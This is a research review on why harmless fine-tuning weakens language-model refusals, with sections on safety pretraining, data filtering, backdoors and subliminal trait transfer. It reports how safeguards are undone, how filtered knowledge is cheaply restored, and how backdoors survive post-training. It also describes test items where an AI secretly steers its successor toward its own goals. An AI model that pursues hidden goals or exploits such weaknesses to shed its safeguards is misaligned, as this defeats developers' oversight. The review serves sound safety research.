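Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the first clear evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some of a model's safety training. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, which are collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of replies rated 5.

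| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

These figures come from a single pass through each dataset. For Llama 2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Extra passes didn't always weaken it further, possibly because an overfitted model also gives poorer answers to harmful requests. In both models, refusals weakened most for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning.

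### How much do models lose?

For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 derived models from eight open assistants with 8 to 32 billion weights. The harmful-compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the derived models. The table covers seven of the assistants. The researchers fine-tuned each of these 15 times with LoRA, using five harmless datasets and three random seeds.

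| Model | Rate before | Runs that weakened refusals | Rate after those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |

The type of data made a large difference. Alpaca, Dolly and a set of coding instructions weakened refusals in 54 of 63 runs. School maths problems and medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 42 runs, and all 3 were maths runs on OLMo 2. With the same model and dataset, changing the random seed also moved the rate by up to 26 points.

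Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA, raising Llama 3.1's rate to between 54% and 84% on the three instruction datasets. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast with only 100 Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning raised the same model's rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, while the rate after LoRA was 2.4%. But with 5,000 examples, LoRA raised it to 44.8%.

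The settings for full fine-tuning in that study were harsh. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who noticed such a drop would probably not use the model, so these results may overstate how much fine-tuning reduces refusals in practice.

Fine-tuning on narrow classification tasks can also weaken refusals, though usually by less. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from five families on four tasks: sorting news, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. The average rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. It rose by about 13 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B but by less than 1 point in GLM-4-9B. Llama 3 complied slightly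 less often after training on yes-or-no questions than before.

Those rates start high partly because of the model that judged the replies. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge scored harmful compliance at about 43% after fine-tuning. A second judge labeled only 80 of 2,400 replies harmful, about 3%, up from 56 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning weakened refusals according to both judges, but rates aren't comparable between studies that use different judges.

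Some contradictions are harder to explain. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on school maths, whereas Cao and colleagues found that the same model kept refusing harmful requests. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training on a cleaned version of Alpaca barely reduced that model's safety, but ordinary Alpaca weakened it in every run by Cao and colleagues. Differences in training settings, data cleaning and scoring could all contribute, so a developer can't assume that a dataset is safe because it did no harm in someone else's test.

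None of these studies tested a current frontier model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, is the only commercial model they tested, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are equally fragile.

### Which examples do the damage?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, estimate how much each training example contributes to the loss. They first find two directions in the space of weights. One leads from the original model to a copy with extra safety training, and the other leads to a copy trained to give harmful answers. For each example, they then calculate

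risk = Σ (u·d − u·s),

where u is the direction in which one training step on the example would move a weight matrix, d is the unsafe direction and s is the safe one. All three have length 1, and the sum runs over the matrices that LoRA changes. An example with harmless content can still get a high score if it pushes the weights towards the unsafe copy.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples moved its weights steadily in the unsafe direction. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 early in training, when the weights were moving fastest, but then dropped below 1 as they moved more slowly. A developer who checks safety only early in training could therefore miss most of the loss.

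Removing the riskiest examples is unlikely to solve the problem. Guo and colleagues used two older scoring methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples predicted to do the least harm to Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning on these examples still raised harmful compliance to 53% with one method and 67% with the other, compared with 76% for random examples.

### Why would harmless data affect refusals at all?

Fine-tuning on data without harmful requests can still affect refusals, although the two-weight example might suggest otherwise. A request for a recipe and a request for bomb-making instructions have a lot in common, so training on one can also change the response to the other.

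Derived models that comply with harmful requests still seem to distinguish them internally from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained it to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original assistant, then applied it unchanged to the derived models. At the last word of the request, the probe separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 derived models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

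The change showed up later, at the last position before the model starts its answer. There, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the other models. Harmful requests, especially those the model went on to answer, had moved towards the harmless ones. Across all the derived models, those with a smaller remaining gap tended to show a larger increase in compliance (correlation −0.87).

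This is strong evidence against simple forgetting, but a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The probe was also less accurate on requests from new sources, even in the original models.

Guo and colleagues likewise argue that fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They restored 97% of a safe model's preference for refusal words by copying its final-layer activations into its weakened version. This result is less informative than it looks, because the final layer's output directly determines the next word.

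### Safety in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. The base version of Llama 2 complied with 69% of harmful requests, but with only 2% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pre-training had already taught it how such a sentence usually continues. A model can therefore become much safer just by learning to open with a refusal.

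Comparing base models with their safety-trained versions supported this idea. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 complied 42% of the time.

If safety depends on a reply's first few words, a small amount of training could be enough to change them. The models that Guo and colleagues weakened only partly fit this account. In a Llama model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples before the harmless fine-tuning, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a Llama model that had received only 256, the same step cut it from 85.7% to 34.9%, so something beyond the opening words had changed.

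Qi, Panda and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a reply had begun with harmful text. This training cut its compliance rate from 42% to 3% when five harmful tokens were supplied, and later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the model's safety less. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages also has more effect later in a reply. It suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

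### A pull back towards pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that further training pulls a model back towards its pre-training behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat the model as a program for compressing text, since better predictions mean that the text takes up less space. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, their theorem implies that, for each older dataset,

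size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ constant.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" argues that if the pre-training text is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, later fine-tuning worsens the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training text. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further.

In one experiment, researchers saved versions of a model at different points in its fine-tuning and trained each to imitate another. Moving back towards the base model was easier than moving away from it. For Llama 2 on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 when a late version imitated an early one and 0.235 when an early version imitated a late one. The researchers also found that models with more safety training lost their safety faster at first when trained on unsafe answers. The initial drop was steeper in larger models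 and in those with more pre-training.

The second experiment used data that directly opposed the safety training, so it doesn't show that harmless data has the same effect. The theorem also assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, but developers normally fine-tune without the earlier data. And elasticity doesn't explain why general instructions weaken refusals far more often than medical questions do. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the largest Qwen3 model lost less than the smallest. If Ji and colleagues are right, safety should last longer when developers build it in during pre-training.

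### Learning not to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues focus on harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, often because they sound dangerous. Fine-tuning on helpful answers to these requests teaches the model to answer them. The model might learn to answer only harmless requests like these, or it might become less likely to refuse any request, including harmful ones it never saw in training.

In one comparison, Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on four harmless datasets that had the same answers but differed in how often the model initially refused the requests. As the refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the average harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's replies to harmful requests rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 on a five-point scale. When the model could fit the data with a narrow rule, little of the effect spread to harmful requests. Each of the four results comes from one training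 run, but the trend is consistent.

This shows that unlearning refusals of harmless requests can weaken refusals of harmful ones. But such unlearning probably isn't the main reason ordinary datasets weaken safety training. Llama 3.1 initially refused only 3% of a sample of Alpaca questions, which left few refusals to unlearn.

The probe results fit both this explanation and the one about opening words, because harmful requests came to look more like harmless ones just before the reply began. The explanations may all be partly right, but none yet predicts how much safety a given dataset will remove.

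### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also introduce a new fault. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants to write insecure code and found that the assistants also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from losing the ability to refuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such a model can still refuse direct harmful requests while behaving badly in open-ended conversation.

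Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the model learned the narrow data better. Changing the schedule of step sizes didn't clearly reduce misalignment in models that learned the data equally well. The base model may have some influence on which questions get misaligned answers, because its safety scores on individual questions correlated at about 0.3 with those of the misaligned models. The narrow training data also affected which questions got misaligned answers.

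### Repairs and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-compliance rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues had much more success by adding safety examples afterwards. Ten were enough to reduce harmful compliance to 0% in models weakened by 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough in models weakened by 5,000. Scores on general tests mostly held steady, but one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. These tests also don't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

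Another approach is to limit how far fine-tuning can change the model. LoRA does this to some extent, but its protection weakens as the data grows. Qi, Panda and colleagues instead restrict changes to the first five tokens of a reply. They multiply the ordinary training update for each token by

2/(1 + r^β),

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original assistant, and β sets the strength of the limit. At the start, r is 1 and the update is unchanged. Once a token has become ten times as likely, a β of 2 shrinks its update to about 2% of normal, while a β of 0.1 leaves 89%. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

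For Llama 2 trained to summarise conversations, the limit cut harmful compliance from 23.4% to 3.2% and lowered the task score only from 51.7 to 50.1. On school maths, it lowered accuracy more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, and reduced harmful compliance less, from 3.3% to 2.0%. Gemma lost almost no safety on either task even with ordinary fine-tuning, so the limit was hardly needed. *RefusalGuard*, which is designed to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, also kept much more safety than ordinary LoRA, with competitive maths results.

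A developer can also monitor the model instead of repairing it. Cao and colleagues suggest using their probe at the end of the request, since it keeps working after harmless fine-tuning. The probe would first need more varied training, because on unfamiliar requests it often failed to distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

SafeGene is a reusable safety repair for fine-tuned models. Wang, Kou and colleagues start with a safe assistant and a copy with slightly weakened safety, then train an adapter that makes the copy respond like the original. They keep the adapter only in layers that react more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. To repair a fine-tuned model with the same design, they add α × ΔW to the weights of each selected layer, where ΔW is the adapter's fixed change and α sets its strength. For each new task, they train only α, one number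 per layer, using a few safety examples.

Across the five model families and four tasks, SafeGene cut average harmful compliance from 39.9% to 28.4%, below the 32.2% measured before fine-tuning. Average task accuracy was 90.06% without SafeGene and 90.12% with it. The average with SafeGene includes a gain of 5.9 points for one model on news sorting. In the other 19 cases, accuracy fell slightly, by about a quarter of a point on average. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance on two of the safety tests was 34% with SafeGene and 37% to 41% with three rival repairs, with similar accuracy.

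Building the initial adapter took 3,000 safety examples, and it works only on models with a compatible design. The tests covered single text requests, not long conversations or tool use. Wang, Kou and colleagues say developers still need to check whether the repaired models refuse too many harmless requests.

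## Does safety last longer when it is built in during pre-training?

Small language models keep far more of their refusals after harmless fine-tuning if their pre-training text taught safe behaviour. It is less certain how well they resist harmful fine-tuning. Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training text, but someone who has the missing material can train it back in, sometimes for less than $100.

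Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity predicts an advantage from starting early.

### Filtering, rewriting and adding text

The simplest way to make pre-training safer is to filter out dangerous or toxic documents. Developers can also rewrite these documents to treat the same subjects differently, or add new ones in which AI systems behave well.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering and rewriting to make SafeLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to add context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The researchers then turned those dialogues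 into articles with a moral lesson.

They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, so that the model learned to predict the tag near harmful content. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

### SafeLM after a course of school maths

Maini and colleagues pre-trained models on different mixtures of text, gave them the same instruction and safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school maths problems. Before the maths fine-tuning, the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests afterwards, along with their average scores on nine general tests. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the mixture in the row above.

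| Pre-training text | Harmful compliance after maths | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| + moral articles | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The warning tag and the search procedure together brought the rate down to about 8%. The tag had to be in the pre-training text to work this well. When the researchers introduced it only during instruction training, the rate after maths training was about 30%.

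Filtering alone didn't help. The model trained on only the safest pages complied with harmful requests slightly more often than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think it never learned how to respond to unsafe material. The five-point difference between the two models could also be due to chance.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and design. Both had the same safety post-training. After one pass through the maths problems, SafeLM's harmful-compliance rate rose from 0.16% to 0.80%, while SmolLM2's rose from 2.58% to 14.16%.

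However, SafeLM averaged only 27.42% on four general tests, compared with 48.00% for SmolLM2. On the multiple-choice test MMLU it scored 26.56%, barely better than guessing. Most of the gap between the models probably comes from differences in pre-training unrelated to safety, although Shang and colleagues present safety pre-training as a possible cause. The model that Maini and colleagues trained on ordinary web text was about as weak as their safer ones, with 27.4% on MMLU (see the table above).

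That comparison also suggests that SafeLM doesn't seem safe only because it is too weak to write a usable harmful answer. The equally weak model trained on ordinary text still complied with 38.8% of harmful requests.

The use of maths for fine-tuning is a bigger limitation. In Cao and colleagues' tests on larger models, fine-tuning on school maths rarely weakened refusals, while general instruction data usually did, so SafeLM's results on maths don't show how well it would keep its refusals after fine-tuning on a dataset like Alpaca.

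### Stories about well-behaved AI

The text used to pre-train language models includes a lot about AI, such as science fiction about murderous robots and research on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this material affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant.

Researchers pre-trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human beings, about 9% of the web text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of machine-written news articles, research papers, stories and textbook chapters about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the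 other's.

Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own aims against its developers' intentions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which therefore test whether the effect extends to new situations. All four models then had identical post-training on about 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on preferred answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

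| Text about AI | Base, covered | Base, new | Post-trained, covered | Post-trained, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Bad behaviour added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Good behaviour added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |

Adding documents about good behaviour worked much better than removing text about AI. On the questions these documents covered, the model trained with them outperformed the ordinary one by about 36 points before post-training and 22 points after. It scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven general tests.

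After post-training, the model pre-trained on text about bad behaviour was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But when they added that text only near the end of pre-training, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time.

Good examples also worked when added late. The researchers continued pre-training a finished base model on a billion tokens, half of them from the documents about good behaviour. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action on 15.2% of the covered questions, nearly as low a rate as that of the model trained on such documents throughout. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit by continuing to train an existing base model.

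Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The models mostly kept their previous levels of misalignment and showed no sign of the return towards pre-training behaviour that Ji and colleagues described. But the ordinary model's level didn't change much either, so although the differences between the models lasted, the result doesn't show that alignment from pre-training is more durable than alignment from post-training.

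All four models still developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. The documents about good behaviour did not consistently protect against it.

The test is also fairly easy to pass. The models only had to pick between two options, and the researchers had written the documents with these questions in mind. With a prompt describing it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the best of the four models chose the misaligned option on 9.3% of the covered questions. OLMo 2, a model of similar size that was not trained on the added documents, did so on 7.7%. Different pre-training or post-training can therefore produce an equally good score.

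### Passing durable safety to other models

Few developers can afford to repeat pre-training for every model they want to make safer. Shang and colleagues tried to transfer SafeLM's durable refusals to ordinary models by distillation, with SafeLM as the teacher and SmolLM2 as the student.

The student writes an answer to a prompt from SafeLM's safety data. At each position in the answer, both models give a probability for every possible next token, p for the student and q for the teacher. The loss at that position is

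Σ p log(p/q),

summed over the tokens the student considers most likely. Suppose the student gives a harmful word a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the word adds about 1.96 to the loss, but if the teacher gives it 0.4, it adds only 0.11. Training therefore mainly reduces the probability of words that the student favours and the teacher would avoid. To preserve the student's general abilities, the full loss gives this term a weight of 0.7 and ordinary instruction training a weight of 0.3.

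The researchers also tried two variations, one with a teacher whose safety came only from post-training and one in which the teacher wrote the answers. All the models in the table had the same kind of safety post-training. The last column is the average score on four general tests.

| Model | Harmful compliance before maths | After maths | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
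| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| SmolLM2, SafeLM writes the answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, student writes the answers | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

Fine-tuning on maths raised the harmful-compliance rate by 5.00 points after the full method, compared with 11.58 after ordinary safety training. The student also kept its general abilities. Neither variation made refusals more durable, so the improvement depended on both the safety-pretrained teacher and the student's own answers. Shang and colleagues explain that a student that sees only the teacher's answers gets no correction for the harmful continuations it would write itself.

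The benefit was smaller for larger students from another model family. After training on maths, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights complied with 11.86% of harmful requests if it had earlier been distilled, and 16.66% if it had been given ordinary safety training. The teacher and student split text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to match up the tokens before comparing probabilities. Without careful matching, distillation gave worse results than ordinary safety training on a smaller Llama model.

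The safety gained through distillation also disappeared when enough of the new data was unsafe. In a separate test, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the maths data with unsafe questions and answers. With no unsafe data, the distilled SmolLM2 complied with 21.4% of harmful requests and the ordinary version with 38.4%. With 10% unsafe data, the rates rose to 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards the distilled version was no longer safer. SafeLM itself complied less often, with 23.2% of harmful requests at 20% unsafe data and 40.8% at 40%.

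These results suggest that safety can last without being built in during pre-training. SmolLM2 had an ordinary pre-training run, and later training still made its refusals more durable. The kind of training may matter as much as when it happens. But SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher, so the method may work less well with other teachers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering has worked better at keeping a model from learning particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained language models with 6.9 billion weights after removing text related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the web text. Another version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the higher-quality data added at the end of training.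 Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did much worse on a test of knowledge related to biological threats and showed no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Anthropic's filtering experiment, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a more modest effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut by a third the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge and preserved useful abilities.

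Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, overstated the filtered model's resistance to further training when he said in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that it "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, if the attacker already had suitable text.

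Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn to predict hidden parts of a protein's sequence. Biologists use these models to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for others. Larger models lost more performance on viral proteins because, without filtering, they would have learned more from the viral data. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored average performance on both tasks tested, predicting hidden parts of sequences and predicting the effects of mutations. This cost less than $80, even for the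 largest model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the filtered knowledge in biological models.

The two filtering studies differ less in their findings than in their standards for durability. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards added after pre-training, and filtering did more than ten times better. Maiwald and colleagues judged it against the resources an attacker could have. The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are about 0.05% of the pre-training data, and the protein models recovered with less than 0.5%.

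In the protein experiments, recovery took more resources in larger models, so Maiwald and colleagues think the resources needed could become a real obstacle to recovery in much larger ones. However, they trained each model only once and didn't count the effort of finding the data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but other dangerous knowledge may be harder to collect. The tests also measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

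### Missing knowledge and trained refusals

The two-weight example suggests why a gap in knowledge might survive ordinary fine-tuning longer than a refusal does. Training on unrelated data can't supply the missing knowledge, though training on examples that contain it can do so quickly.

One of Shang and colleagues' experiments fits this pattern. They fine-tuned a *Deep Ignorance* model on school maths, and its score on a biological threat test barely changed, from 24.63% to 25.19%. When they did the same to a model that had learned about biological threats and then gone through a standard unlearning method, its score rose from 28.07% to 36.25%. The maths problems contained no biology, so the unlearning had probably hidden some of the knowledge without erasing it.

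Fine-tuning can more easily disrupt refusals by accident because refusing is a way of responding to requests, and most fine-tuning data consists of requests with helpful answers. Safety pre-training may help because it trains the model to refuse in far more contexts, so fine-tuning on a narrow dataset changes less of the behaviour. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

This difference may also explain why filtering gives mixed results. A model can't recite a fact it never learned, but leaving harmful material out of its training text doesn't teach it to refuse requests. SafeLM needed examples of refusals, and the models in *Alignment Pretraining* did best with examples of good behaviour.

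Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for instance by a search tool.

A model may also work out harmful answers from harmless text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They counted statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, since a patient may need the warning, but counted answers to the reverse question, which drug causes heart failure, as harmful. They removed all the harmful reverse statements, pre-trained a small model on the rest and taught it to refuse harmful questions. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still gave the harmful answer 43.2% of the time. When they rewrote the harmful statements as warnings instead of removing them, the rate was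 higher, at 62.0%.

Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues got a better balance by inserting the verdict "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage of the pre-training text. An unsafe verdict ended the text, so the model learned to stop there. This reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions. The model had only 135 million weights and its world was very simple, but the experiment shows how a model can still infer harmful statements after a filter has removed them all.

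O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering couldn't prevent the model from using dangerous information in the prompt, but the post-training method made this harder. None of their defences, alone or combined, withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information in the prompt.

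## Can hidden traits pass from one model to another through shared weights?

Hidden traits can pass between models in two ways. A derived model can inherit a trait because it starts from weights that already contain it. A model can also pick up a trait from training data that another model generated, even when the data seems unrelated to the trait. This second kind of transfer is usually much stronger when both models started from the same base model.

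### Backdoors that outlast adaptation

A backdoor is easy to overlook because the model behaves normally until its input contains the planted pattern. In 2017, Gu and colleagues built a backdoor into a classifier of American street signs and then retrained the network on Swedish ones. The backdoor survived, and accuracy fell by 25% on average when the pattern was present. As with Salman and colleagues' yellow square, the new training data didn't contain the pattern, so retraining didn't correct the network's response to it.

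Hidden traits can also carry over in language models. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a developer who tested only the news task would not have noticed the backdoor.

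Post-training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed a model with 4 billion weights through three stages of clean post-training. After the first stage, one backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts in 92.0% of cases. The figure was 91.3% after the second stage and 92.7% after the third. Another backdoor, tied to a rare piece of text, stayed at 10% to 14%. Before post-training, even the stronger backdoor seldom worked because the base model hadn't yet learned the chat format, so testing only the base model could miss it.

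Weaknesses in a base model tend to recur in models derived from it, as Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away*.

### Preferences passed through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can acquire another model's preferences from meaningless data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical request, for up to ten more values after 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711. The researchers discarded every reply that contained anything besides numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls more often than before fine-tuning.

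The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*). But it did not appear when the teacher and student were built on different base models, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Owls*).

This is a form of distillation, so its dependence on a shared base model needs a separate explanation. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical one.

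### Why a shared start matters

Zhang and Chen (2026) set out the core of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. The teacher and student share starting weights θ₀, and the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d, where d is a small change. The matrix J records how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes slightly, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's initial outputs by about Jd.

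Suppose the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start, the gradient of this loss is −JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. One training step with step size η changes the student's weights by

Δ = η JᵀJd.

To check whether this change points towards the teacher, take its product with d:

d·Δ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖².

Because a squared length can't be negative, the step moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, unless Jd is zero and the student doesn't move. This holds whatever the training inputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, d is the direction that lowers the loss for that trait fastest, so the student's loss for the trait also falls, or at worst stays the same.

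In the two-weight model, for example, the teacher and student both start with weights (1, 2), and the trait is the output for the input (0, 1), which is 2 at first. Training moves the teacher's weights to (1, 2.4). The student is never trained on (0, 1). It is trained only to match the teacher's output for (1, 1), which is 3.4, while its own is 3. With a step size of 0.5, the student's weights move to (1.2, 2.2), and its output for (0, 1) rises from 2 to 2.2.

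A student that starts at (3, 1) answers 4 on the training input, which is too high. The same training step moves it to (2.7, 0.7), where it imitates the teacher better on that input. But its answer to (0, 1), which measures the trait, falls from 1 to 0.7, further from the teacher's 2.4.

### From one step to a whole training run

The proof covers only the first training step, after which both J and the student's weights have changed. Zhang and Chen tested longer training by teaching a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights as this teacher and trained only on random noise, imitating six extra teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. It still learned to recognise digits almost as well as the teacher. Its accuracy fell when the teacher's weights had moved very far from the shared start, where the approximation behind the proof no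 longer holds.

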